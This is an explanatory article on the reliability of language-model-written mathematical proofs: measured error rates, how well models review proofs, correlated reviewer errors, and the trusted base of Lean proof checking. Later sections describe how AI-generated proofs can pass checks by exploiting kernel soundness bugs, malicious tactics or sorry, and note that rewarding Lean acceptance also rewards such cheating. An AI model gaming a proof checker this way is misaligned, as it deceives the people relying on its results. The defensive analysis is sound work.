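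A blogger gave the map to 14 models that had no web access, presenting it as something the user might have discovered. Seven confirmed it, five rejected it on the grounds that the determinant wasn't constant, one ran out of space, and one asked for more information. The blogger then repeated the test, this time saying that a cat had produced the formula by jumping on the keyboard. The answers were broadly similar, though at least one model that had rejected the map now accepted it. Each prompt was run only once, so that change could easily be chance. The five rejections show that a model can write out a supposed disproof of a true statement, even when anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm the statement.

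### How often it happens

These cases give almost no evidence of how often proofs written with language models go wrong. Somebody noticed each error and thought it interesting enough to describe, and nobody knows how many similar proofs were correct or how many similar errors remain undetected. Even a large release gives only a rough lower limit on the error rate. The three retractions from OpenAI's October release come to less than 1% of its roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but the papers are only weeks old and may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

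First Proof provides better figures because experts grade every submission. In the second batch, in June 2026, two or three referees read each of 39 proofs from four systems and gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A proof that needed only minor revisions still passed, so it could contain a few easily corrected errors. At least one system produced a passing proof for seven of the ten problems.

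The most successful system, ProofCouncil, can send its work to several other models for criticism. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts its score at six or seven, because some grades were borderline, and the score of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone at four or five. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the full system cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single model.

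The proofs that went wrong often contained more than one error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the referees' reports into a list of errors and their locations. It counts 24 errors across 16 proofs, even after excluding one system because its proofs contained so many. A reader who has found and fixed one error in a model's proof therefore shouldn't assume it was the only one.

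The third batch, in October, used ten new problems and a different scoring rule. Referees could give a wrong solution a negative score, while a blank answer or an openly partial result received zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* lists the number of problems that each system passed:

| System | Passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
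| Humanize | 0 |

The table does not show that 30% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs are wrong. A system can fail a problem by admitting that it has no full solution, which misleads nobody, and it can pass with small errors. Ten problems are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample of research mathematics, a score of seven would be compatible with a long-run pass rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The sample was not random, because at least for the second batch, the organizers wanted problems that needed an unusual idea. They tried the candidates on several models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten finally used. Error rates on more routine mathematics should be lower.

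Error rates could be higher in fields with little published work. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best when a problem resembled results already in the literature. Three of the four systems solved one problem by adapting the proof of an earlier theorem by the same mathematician. A new theorem about the oversight of AI systems may have no earlier proof to adapt.

Larger collections of flawed proofs exist, but they describe the kinds of error better than the rates. *LeanPRM* (2026) contains 10,634 proofs, mostly of problems from two existing collections, and labels 4,264 of them incorrect. That 40% is a product of how the collection was made, since its makers filtered both the correct and the incorrect proofs. Its labels do give an idea of what to look for. Six of its ten classes of error are mathematical:

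- unjustified assumptions
- invalid bounds in inequalities
- wrong examples or constructions
- missing cases or side conditions
- faulty algebraic identities
- errors in reasoning about divisibility or remainders

A program assigned the labels without human annotators. Claude Opus 5 reread a sample without seeing the labels and disagreed with the label on one of the 52 proofs marked correct. The classes describe faults in single steps, so a proof that answers the wrong question would be hard to classify, since it could have no faulty step.

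### Mistakes that people make too

Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so their work is an imperfect standard for comparison. FrontierMath is a set of 350 hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), after an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the set, found errors in 42%, revised 135 problems and removed 12. A mistake in a test problem or its answer is different from a mistake in a published proof, so the 42% can't be compared with the scores from First Proof. But it shows how many errors careful people can miss when nobody has a strong reason to recheck.

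People also make all the mathematical mistakes described in this section. They reverse inequalities, misremember standard facts, and prove a special case but think they have proved the general one. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* describes how Terence Tao found a subtle gap in one of his own papers when he ran the argument through Lean. A step that had seemed clear lacked a rigorous justification. People also defer to one another, but a referee who is told that a paper contains an error is unlikely to report one in a lemma that doesn't exist.

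Model-written proofs differ most clearly from human ones in where they give detail. Mathematicians usually write the most about the steps they found hardest and pass quickly over routine ones, and readers rely on this when deciding where to slow down. Model-written proofs often do the reverse. The First Proof referees repeatedly found solutions that went through routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes with only a remark that a key claim follows from "standard arguments".

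Henry Yuen had the same complaint about OpenAI's chapter on games, which builds on a theorem he proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version. But he objects that the chapter explains the setup at length and introduces the crucial new construction late, as if it were obvious. If a person had written a paper this way, he writes, he would suspect them of hiding something.

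A model's proof may have no hidden flaw, and the construction Yuen had in mind may be sound, but sound and unsupported steps can look alike to a reader. People who bluff through a step often reveal it by becoming vague or changing notation, whereas a model can write a false step in the same confident, well-organized prose as a true one. Someone who reads such a proof in the usual way, slowing down where the author did, will spend most of the time on the parts least likely to be wrong.

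## Checking by human readers and by other models

The length of a step in a model's proof is a poor guide to how likely the step is to contain an error, so a careful reader needs another way to decide which steps to check most closely. Mathematicians have several methods that predate language models.

### How to read a long proof

One way to check a proof is to work backward from the final argument. That argument uses certain lemmas, those lemmas use others, and the chain stops at the hypotheses or at results from the literature. A list of these dependencies shows which lemmas the most other steps depend on and which the theorem doesn't need. It also exposes circular arguments, in which two lemmas rely on each other. For each use of a lemma, the reader can note what the argument needs and what the lemma states. Comparing the two would have exposed the error in the retracted computer science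 paper. It wouldn't help with a lemma that states exactly what the argument needs but has a faulty proof.

A reader checking a proof has to go through its steps, and the questions to ask depend on the kind of step. Wang and colleagues built their error-finding system, FaithSieve, around a list of such questions. If a proof splits into cases, do the cases cover everything? If it offers an object as an example, does the object have the required property? If it replaces the goal with a new one, does the new goal imply the old one, or only the other way round?

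Readers can find missing conditions by testing extreme cases. One example is a classic joke proof that all horses are the same color. Any one horse is the same color as itself. If the horses in every group of n share a color, then in a group of n + 1, all the horses but the first share a color, and so do all the horses but the last. These two smaller groups overlap, so all n + 1 horses match. A reader who tests this step with five horses will find nothing wrong, but with two horses the smaller groups have one horse each and don't overlap, so the step fails. Testing the ends of a range can still miss an error that occurs only in the middle.

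A reader can also test a lemma's proof by applying it to a similar statement that is false. The usual proof that √2 is irrational supposes that √2 = p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so 2 divides p², so 2 divides p, which leads to a contradiction. If the author gives no reason for the step from p² to p, the same argument with 4 in place of 2 seems to prove that √4 is irrational, although √4 = 2. The step works for 2 because 2 is prime, but it fails for 4, which divides 2² without dividing 2. A reader can find steps that lack a reason this way, but only if they can think of a suitable false statement.

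Numerical tests quickly catch wrong signs, wrong constants and reversed inequalities. FaithSieve sends purely numerical claims to a computer algebra program for this reason. Sometimes a numerical test is conclusive. For example, if two polynomials in one variable have degree at most d and agree at d + 1 points, they are the same polynomial. More often, agreement is only evidence. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every n from 2 to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

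A search for counterexamples is more deliberate, because the reader looks for the cases most likely to make a step fail. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) describes a proof in a 1992 paper by the economist Kocherlakota, which assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles to a limit must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample. It swings between −1 and 1 forever, but more and more slowly, and by t = 10,000 it changes by at most about 0.005 from one term to the next. A computer trying random sequences would be unlikely to find one like this. The counterexample refutes only that step of the proof. The theorem is true, and Kocherlakota and Toda published a correct proof in 2023.

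All of this takes time, and readers miss problems even in published papers. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to formalize published research in economics and computation. The project has found unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal mistakes so far.

### How well models find errors

Two rates describe a reviewer: the share of wrong proofs it rejects (its detection rate) and the share of correct proofs it rejects (its false-alarm rate). Many tests combine them in one number called balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong proofs rejected and the share of correct proofs accepted. *LeanPRM* gives scores for four commercial models on several tests, in percent:

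| Model | Every step labeled correctly (LeanPRM-Bench) | Balanced accuracy (Hard2Verify) | Balanced accuracy (IMO-GradingBench) | First error located (PRMBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 47.1 |

At least on these tests, the models are much better at judging a whole solution than at locating its first error. The balanced accuracies also don't distinguish between missed errors and false alarms, which matters to anyone who relies on a review. A reviewer that rejects 75% of wrong proofs and 5% of correct ones scores 85%, and so does one that rejects 95% of wrong proofs and 25% of correct ones. If a fifth of all proofs are wrong, about 6% of the first reviewer's approvals are mistaken, compared with under 2% of the second's.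 But about half of the second reviewer's rejections are false alarms that somebody has to investigate.

Language models can locate errors in proofs more accurately with help from Lean. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones, asking it to name the first faulty step of each proof or declare the proof correct. On its own, the model was right on 72.3% of the olympiad problems and 75.0% of the university-level ones. FaithSieve breaks each proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and uses the results only when the translation seems faithful. With the same model, it was right on 81.4% of the olympiad problems and 84.5% of the university-level ones.

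All these scores depend on the proofs being labeled correctly. When Claude Opus 5 reread the *LeanPRM* sample without the labels, it found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labeled incorrect. A second audit suggested that wrong labels were the main reason for this apparent miss rate of 43%. A program had marked a step wrong when its Lean version failed, and Lean code can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. The model judged between 77% and 93% of the steps it examined that had failed in this way to be sound, depending on the type of failure, so those proofs were removed from the collection. Some wrong labels probably remain, because the model also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error.

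### Known errors in published economics

Benchmarks consist mostly of short proofs by students or models. Toda ran a test closer to refereeing. He took four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped find or correct, and asked several models whether each paper's key result was right.

The cleanest test was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, which has more than 2,000 citations and had no published correction until May 2026. One step of the proof assumes that because a certain quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach its long-run value, but the proof doesn't rule out that the rate grows without limit. Every model first endorsed the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash defended it through several rounds of objections, each time with a new and plausible argument, and changed its answer only when Toda uploaded the correction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro said other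 parts of the proof needed more rigor but called the faulty part "essentially correct". When Toda asked why the step followed, it agreed that the step was unjustified. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample with a complete proof, different from the published one.

ChatGPT Pro did better on Kocherlakota's paper. It found the flaw from the first prompt, gave a counterexample and proved the original theorem, with a proof Toda considers more elegant than the published correction. Toda nevertheless writes in the abstract that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The results on Tirole's paper are consistent with that claim, but the result on Kocherlakota's contradicts it unless ChatGPT Pro was recalling the 2023 correction from its training data, which is possible.

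Four papers are too few to establish a detection rate, and newer models have come out since. The study also included no correct papers, so it gives no false-alarm rate. It does show that asking a model why a particular step follows can be much more informative than asking whether the proof is right, but the person asking has to suspect the step first. A fluent defense can also deter a reader from objecting. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fluent explanations made incorrect conclusions particularly hard to reject.

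### A 940-page draft

In November 2026 models took part in a much larger review. On the day that Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The draft was 940 pages long and "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months and giving extensive feedback, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to spend another year on the writing before announcing the proof.

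According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had told him of problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 25 November Masullo himself regarded the draft as far from ready.

Masullo and Conrad already knew that the draft had scattered gaps, according to *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 大皖新闻. Some of the reported problems may have been among those gaps, so we can't conclude that the models did in hours what an expert had failed to do in months. Nobody has published a count of the problems or of the false alarms that people discarded before writing to Vakil. The episode is good evidence that models can help people find real faults in a very long proof within a day, but it is not evidence that a proof is correct when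 models find no faults in it.

### What three approvals are worth

One review is unreliable. Asking for several can catch more errors, but it helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 proofs are wrong, and a reviewer misses an error 30% of the time but never rejects a good proof. The reviewer approves all 800 good proofs and 60 wrong ones, so about 7% of the approved proofs are wrong. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and makes mistakes independently of the first, it passes 30% of those 60 wrong proofs, or 18. A third independent reviewer passes 5.4 of those on average, so about 0.7% of the proofs approved by all three are wrong.

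Now suppose that all three reviewers share the same blind spots. The second and third miss the same 60 errors as the first, so 7% of the approved proofs are still wrong despite the money spent on the extra reviews.

Two reviewers are independent here if, among wrong proofs, the chance that one misses the error is the same whether or not the other missed it. Using separate conversations or models from different companies doesn't guarantee this, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to see.

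Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between missing errors independently and all missing the same ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proofs are wrong, and that 20 of those 200 contain an error that no reviewer of this kind can see. Suppose also that each reviewer misses 30% of the wrong proofs overall, and that reviewers miss the visible errors independently. Then 2.7% of the proofs that three reviewers approve are wrong. More reviewers can't lower this below 2.4%, because the 20 proofs with invisible errors always get through.

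### How alike the mistakes are

In *LeanPRM*, all four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 of the 200 test proofs. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect fewer than one such proof, given their individual scores. The test set's own labels may be wrong for some of these proofs, in which case the models were right about them. But the overlap is too large for independence to be a sensible default assumption.

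*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on general test questions. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models had no publicly stated connection.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what two reviewers miss together. If they miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss an error is

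p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, the share missed by both is 9% when ρ is 0 and 30% when ρ is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. None of these studies measured the correlation between models on research-level proofs, where models have fewer familiar examples to draw on and the correlation could be higher or lower.

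### Making reviewers less alike

Using models from different families, such as Claude and Gemini, may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on short true-or-false claims. In their main comparison, they read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

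The formula shows why the gain is small. In the example with 1,000 proofs, two approvals at a correlation of 0.36 leave 4.0% of the approved proofs wrong. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but having each reviewer miss 20% of errors instead of 30% reduces it to 2.4%. Accuracy is therefore usually a better basis for choosing a second reviewer than model family.

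A model that reviews its own proof may be too lenient. Gorbett and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models prefer text they generated themselves. Hiding who wrote the proof is easy and may reduce this bias, but a model may still favor its own style. The evidence that hiding authorship improves proof checking is indirect.

The instructions given to a model matter more clearly, as Petrov and colleagues found when they asked a small model for disproofs instead of proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) applies this in economic theory by pairing Claude Opus 4.8 with a hostile verifier from another company, OpenAI's Codex. It also warns that the output that looked most finished was the least verified. But a reviewer told to find a mistake may invent one, as Karagila's did when it attacked a lemma that his paper didn't contain. It is safer to ask for something a person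 can check, such as a counterexample with actual numbers, or the exact sentence that fails and the condition it lacks.

Contradictions can reveal shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two models that do so share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those pairs, the test reveals six shared errors. In the other four, their mistake is consistent, so the test can't distinguish it from agreement on the truth. A reader can test a doubtful lemma the same way by asking a model whether it is true and, in a new conversation, whether its negation is true.

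Reviewers can also do different tasks. One can read the proof, another can run numerical tests, and a third can try to prove or refute a lemma from its statement alone. The third reviewer never sees the author's argument, so a persuasive wrong step in it can't mislead them. If they find their own proof, the lemma is probably true, but the author's proof may still be wrong.

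## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to trust

Fluent prose can make a reviewer miss a wrong step, but it doesn't affect Lean's kernel, which checks only the expression that Lean's tactics build. Most of what can still go wrong happens before or around that check.

### From source code to the kernel

The theorem below is short enough to follow through the whole process. It states that if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold (∧ means "and").

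```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Lean first elaborates this text, which means turning it into a complete expression in Lean's logic. The elaborator works out what each symbol refers to, fills in details that the author left out, and runs the tactics. The result is the proof term:

```lean
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) => @And.intro Q P h.right h.left
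```

The kernel then works out the type of this term, starting with its innermost parts. Since h is a proof of P ∧ Q, h.right is a proof of Q and h.left is a proof of P. The rule `And.intro` takes a proof of Q and a proof of P and returns a proof of Q ∧ P. The whole term is therefore a function that turns any proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of Q ∧ P, as the theorem requires. If h.right and h.left were swapped, `And.intro` would get a proof of P where it needs a proof of Q, and the kernel would reject the term.

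Real proof terms are much longer, because a single tactic such as `ring` can generate a lot of detail, but the kernel applies the same rules to them. The kernel also has to compute, for example to accept 2 + 2 = 4, and it relies on an arithmetic library for very large numbers. When an author defines a new type of object, the kernel generates the rules for reasoning about it. For example, if the author defines the natural numbers as everything that can be reached from 0 by adding 1, the kernel generates the principle of induction. Nobody proves these rules, so a mistake in the code that generates them can make the kernel accept a false one.

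### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound`: if a mathematician decides to treat certain objects as the same, such as 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock, the corresponding new objects are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection isn't empty, a proof may pick a member of it without giving a rule for which one.

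Ordinary mathematics uses all three. Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, a principle that many proofs by contradiction need.

The placeholder `sorry` works by adding another axiom, `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of anything. Here an author uses it to "prove" that 1 = 2, then uses the result in a second theorem (∨ means "or"):

```lean
theorem first : 1 = 2 := sorry
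theorem second : 1 = 2 ∨ 3 = 4 := Or.inl first
```

The second theorem is false, but Lean's editor shows the usual blue check marks beside it because its own proof is complete. The command `#print axioms second` traces everything the theorem depends on and reports the axiom `sorryAx`. If the command reports only the three standard axioms, neither the theorem nor anything it depends on uses `sorry`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a theorem that depends on any other axiom holds only if that axiom is sound.

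If a proof needs a well-known theorem that nobody has formalized yet, the author can legitimately declare it as an extra axiom, so that readers can see what the proof assumes. The author could instead add the same result as a hypothesis of the theorem being proved. The axiom report would then show nothing unusual, and readers would have to notice the hypothesis in the theorem's statement.

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed why the report is worth reading. Lean can settle some claims by compiling and running a program, which is much faster than having the kernel do the computation. Lean then records the program's answer as an axiom. While using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method, the firm found an unusual input for which a text-handling function gave one answer when compiled and another according to its logical definition. The two answers contradict each other,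 and any statement follows from a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks.

The kernel had worked correctly. The axiom report listed the three standard axioms and a fourth for the compiled computation, which was enough to warn a careful reader. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the problem was reported and corrected the mismatch within five days.

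### Why a program that cheats needs stricter tests

The axiom report is usually enough when an author is trying to write a valid proof. It offers less protection against someone who wants to mislead, because the command that produces it runs in the same Lean process as the author's own code. Anyone can write new tactics, and a malicious tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, change how Lean interprets the symbols in a statement, or attack the computer itself. Buzzard recounts in the Xena post that when Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can do) before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

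Rare faults in the kernel also matter more when the author is dishonest. Suppose the kernel wrongly accepts one malformed proof in a trillion. An honest author will almost never produce one of these by mistake, but a program that searches for them can submit one every time. Easwaran's dishonest author does the same thing by looking for numbers that pass Rabin's test.

In a discussion from the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Yury Kudryashov explained that Mathlib relied on Lean's warnings to catch `sorry` and on human review to keep out new axioms. He thought this worked well as long as nobody was deliberately trying to fool the reviewers.

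The current version of *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. This is sensible even if the model intends no deceit. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, it also rewards any other way of getting Lean to accept something.

### Checking from the outside

A simple defense is to replay the proof with lean4checker, which reads the files Lean saved when it built a project and sends their theorems through the kernel again. This catches a theorem that skipped the kernel the first time. However, lean4checker assumes that the saved files have a valid format, and an attacker could corrupt them.

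Replaying also doesn't show that the proved theorem is the one somebody asked for. *SafeVerify* therefore takes two compiled files, one with the required statements and the other with the submitted proofs. It replays both, checks that each required theorem appears with the same name and statement, and allows only the three standard axioms. It doesn't replay the libraries these files import unless the user changes the script.

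*Comparator* offers protection against a more determined attacker. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit organization that develops Lean, built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. It works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as data, so that no submitted code runs during the later checks.
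3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in the submission as in the challenge.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through the official kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

Without the third step, a submission could redefine "prime" and prove an easy theorem with the same wording as a hard one. Compiling the submission outside the sandbox on the same machine before running the check could also let its code alter the challenge file.

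Comparator can't check whether an open-ended answer is the kind that was intended. Suppose a challenge calls for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". Someone can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent, and Comparator will pass it. Its documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission supplies a definition.

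The trusted base of a Lean proof, meaning everything that must be right for the check to mean what people take it to mean, has at least these parts:

| What must be right | What can go wrong | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | It differs from what the author meant | A person reads it |
| Axioms | The proof uses `sorry` or an unsound axiom | Axiom report |
| Lean's records | A theorem skips the kernel | Replay |
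| Link between statement and proof | The submission proves something else | Comparison with a separately stored statement |
| The checking machine | Submitted code tampers with it | Sandbox and export |
| Kernel | It has a soundness bug | Other kernels, including verified ones |
| Compiler and hardware | A correct checker runs incorrectly | Other languages and machines |
| Lean's logic | It contains a contradiction | Proof of consistency relative to set theory |

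In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on screen. He thought that designing proof assistants against such threats "smacks of paranoia". Since October 2026, Lean has had a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the command's strictest setting, `--paranoid`, uses four additional kernels.

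### The soundness bugs of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

The disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled new types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type for each of these. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, a parameter that the type's data never used disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked whether that parameter was well formed. A malformed parameter could lead to a proof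 of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof and from which every other proposition follows.

An author writing ordinary Lean couldn't trigger this bug by accident, because the elaborator does check those parameters. Only code that sends a definition straight to the kernel could trigger it. Some people suggested restricting such code, but de Moura rejected the idea. In Lean's design the elaborator is untrusted, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

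On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference, state that the exploit worked even through Comparator.

Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel missed, but the old version had an unrelated bug. The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the one place that the official kernel didn't check. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report, though he believes the timing was a coincidence.

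A quick patch protects only later checks. Lean checked earlier proofs with a kernel that had the bug, so anyone who relies on an old result should recheck it with a current version.

A week before the Collatz case came to light, Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting that bug required malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator already protected against it. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used a model specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more bugs. By 1 August the developers had fixed all the bugs it found, and nanoda had caught every one.

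Nanoda's record didn't stay perfect. The table combines the Collatz bug with three faults described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*:

| Fault in the official checker | Did it fool nanoda too? |
|---|---|
| Missing check on unused parameters (Collatz) | Only with the help of a second bug, in an old version |
| Failure to reject some malformed expressions when deciding whether they were propositions | Yes |
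| A test of whether two expressions are equal that gave different answers depending on earlier tests | No |
| Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | No |

A second kernel helps a great deal, but both kernels can have the same fault, much as two model reviewers can miss the same error. The number of kernels is a poor measure of protection if some copy others. Lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro, had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported the faulty code from the official kernel.

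All this shows that models can find and exploit kernel bugs when people ask them to. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers at the Lean FRO, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had seen no agent try this without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. He is well placed to hear of such a case, so his remark is some evidence that the behavior is rare. However, a successful exploit would look like an ordinary accepted proof until somebody reran it with a better checker. An agent could also cheat in easier ways, such as proving a weaker statement.

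### Smaller kernels or more of them

Paulson (2026), the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, arguing that Lean's kernel does too much. In systems such as HOL Light, developers construct recursive types and functions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction, because the small kernel still checks every step. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than some other systems.

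He also doubts the value of storing proof terms so that a second program can check them. He compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

The bugs that nanoda caught answer part of this objection. OpenAI's tests produced bad proofs that the official kernel accepted and nanoda rejected. But the people involved were trying to break the official kernel, so nanoda didn't correct anyone's belief in a false theorem.

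Paulson's case for smaller kernels is harder to dismiss, and Lean's developers have taken some steps in that direction. Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds any Lean type definition from five basic types and proves that the resulting rules hold. The tool caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the faulty equality test. De Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, which would be easier to check against their specification.

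### Checkers with their own proofs

The Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers by December. Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, one with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem.

Breitner's first attempt was less ambitious. In July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use set theory to justify each step of a check. Such a checker might have bugs, but everything it accepted would come with its own justification. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned it.

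Con-leche, its successor, has one proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that if con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, then the collection has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set and each object of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

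This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and addresses the worry that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction. The added protection doesn't make checking slower. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 69% as many processor instructions as the official kernel.

The proof covers the algorithm, but a computer runs a compiled program, and Lean's compiler may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug that caused an error in con-leche would be very unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way, so using both gives good protection.

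### Who checks the checker?

Con-leche's proof is itself a Lean proof that the official kernel checked. Anyone who turned to con-leche because they distrusted that kernel might reasonably feel that they still have to trust it.

Con-leche is still useful despite this dependence. Suppose its algorithm could accept a false theorem. Then, if set theory is consistent, the theorem that con-leche is correct would be false, and the official kernel would have accepted a bad proof of it. The known ways to make the kernel accept a bad proof require a deliberate exploit or very unusual conditions, and people can recheck this one proof with kernels that don't share the bug. An attacker who later submits a false theorem can't change the proof of con-leche's correctness. Somebody still has to read the statement of that correctness theorem, as with any formal proof.

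The assumption about set theory can't be removed altogether. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is sound has to assume something that Lean can't prove. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so a contradiction in it would threaten far more than Lean.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Randy Pollack considered a more basic form of the problem, which is how someone could come to believe a theorem from a formal proof that is too long to read. He reduced this to whether the reader can believe a small checker, which raises much the same difficulties as believing a proof in a journal. He conceded that the reduction isn't completely successful, because the reader also needs to know that a physical machine ran the checker properly. This is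 knowledge about the world, and Tymoczko had made the same point about the four-color theorem.

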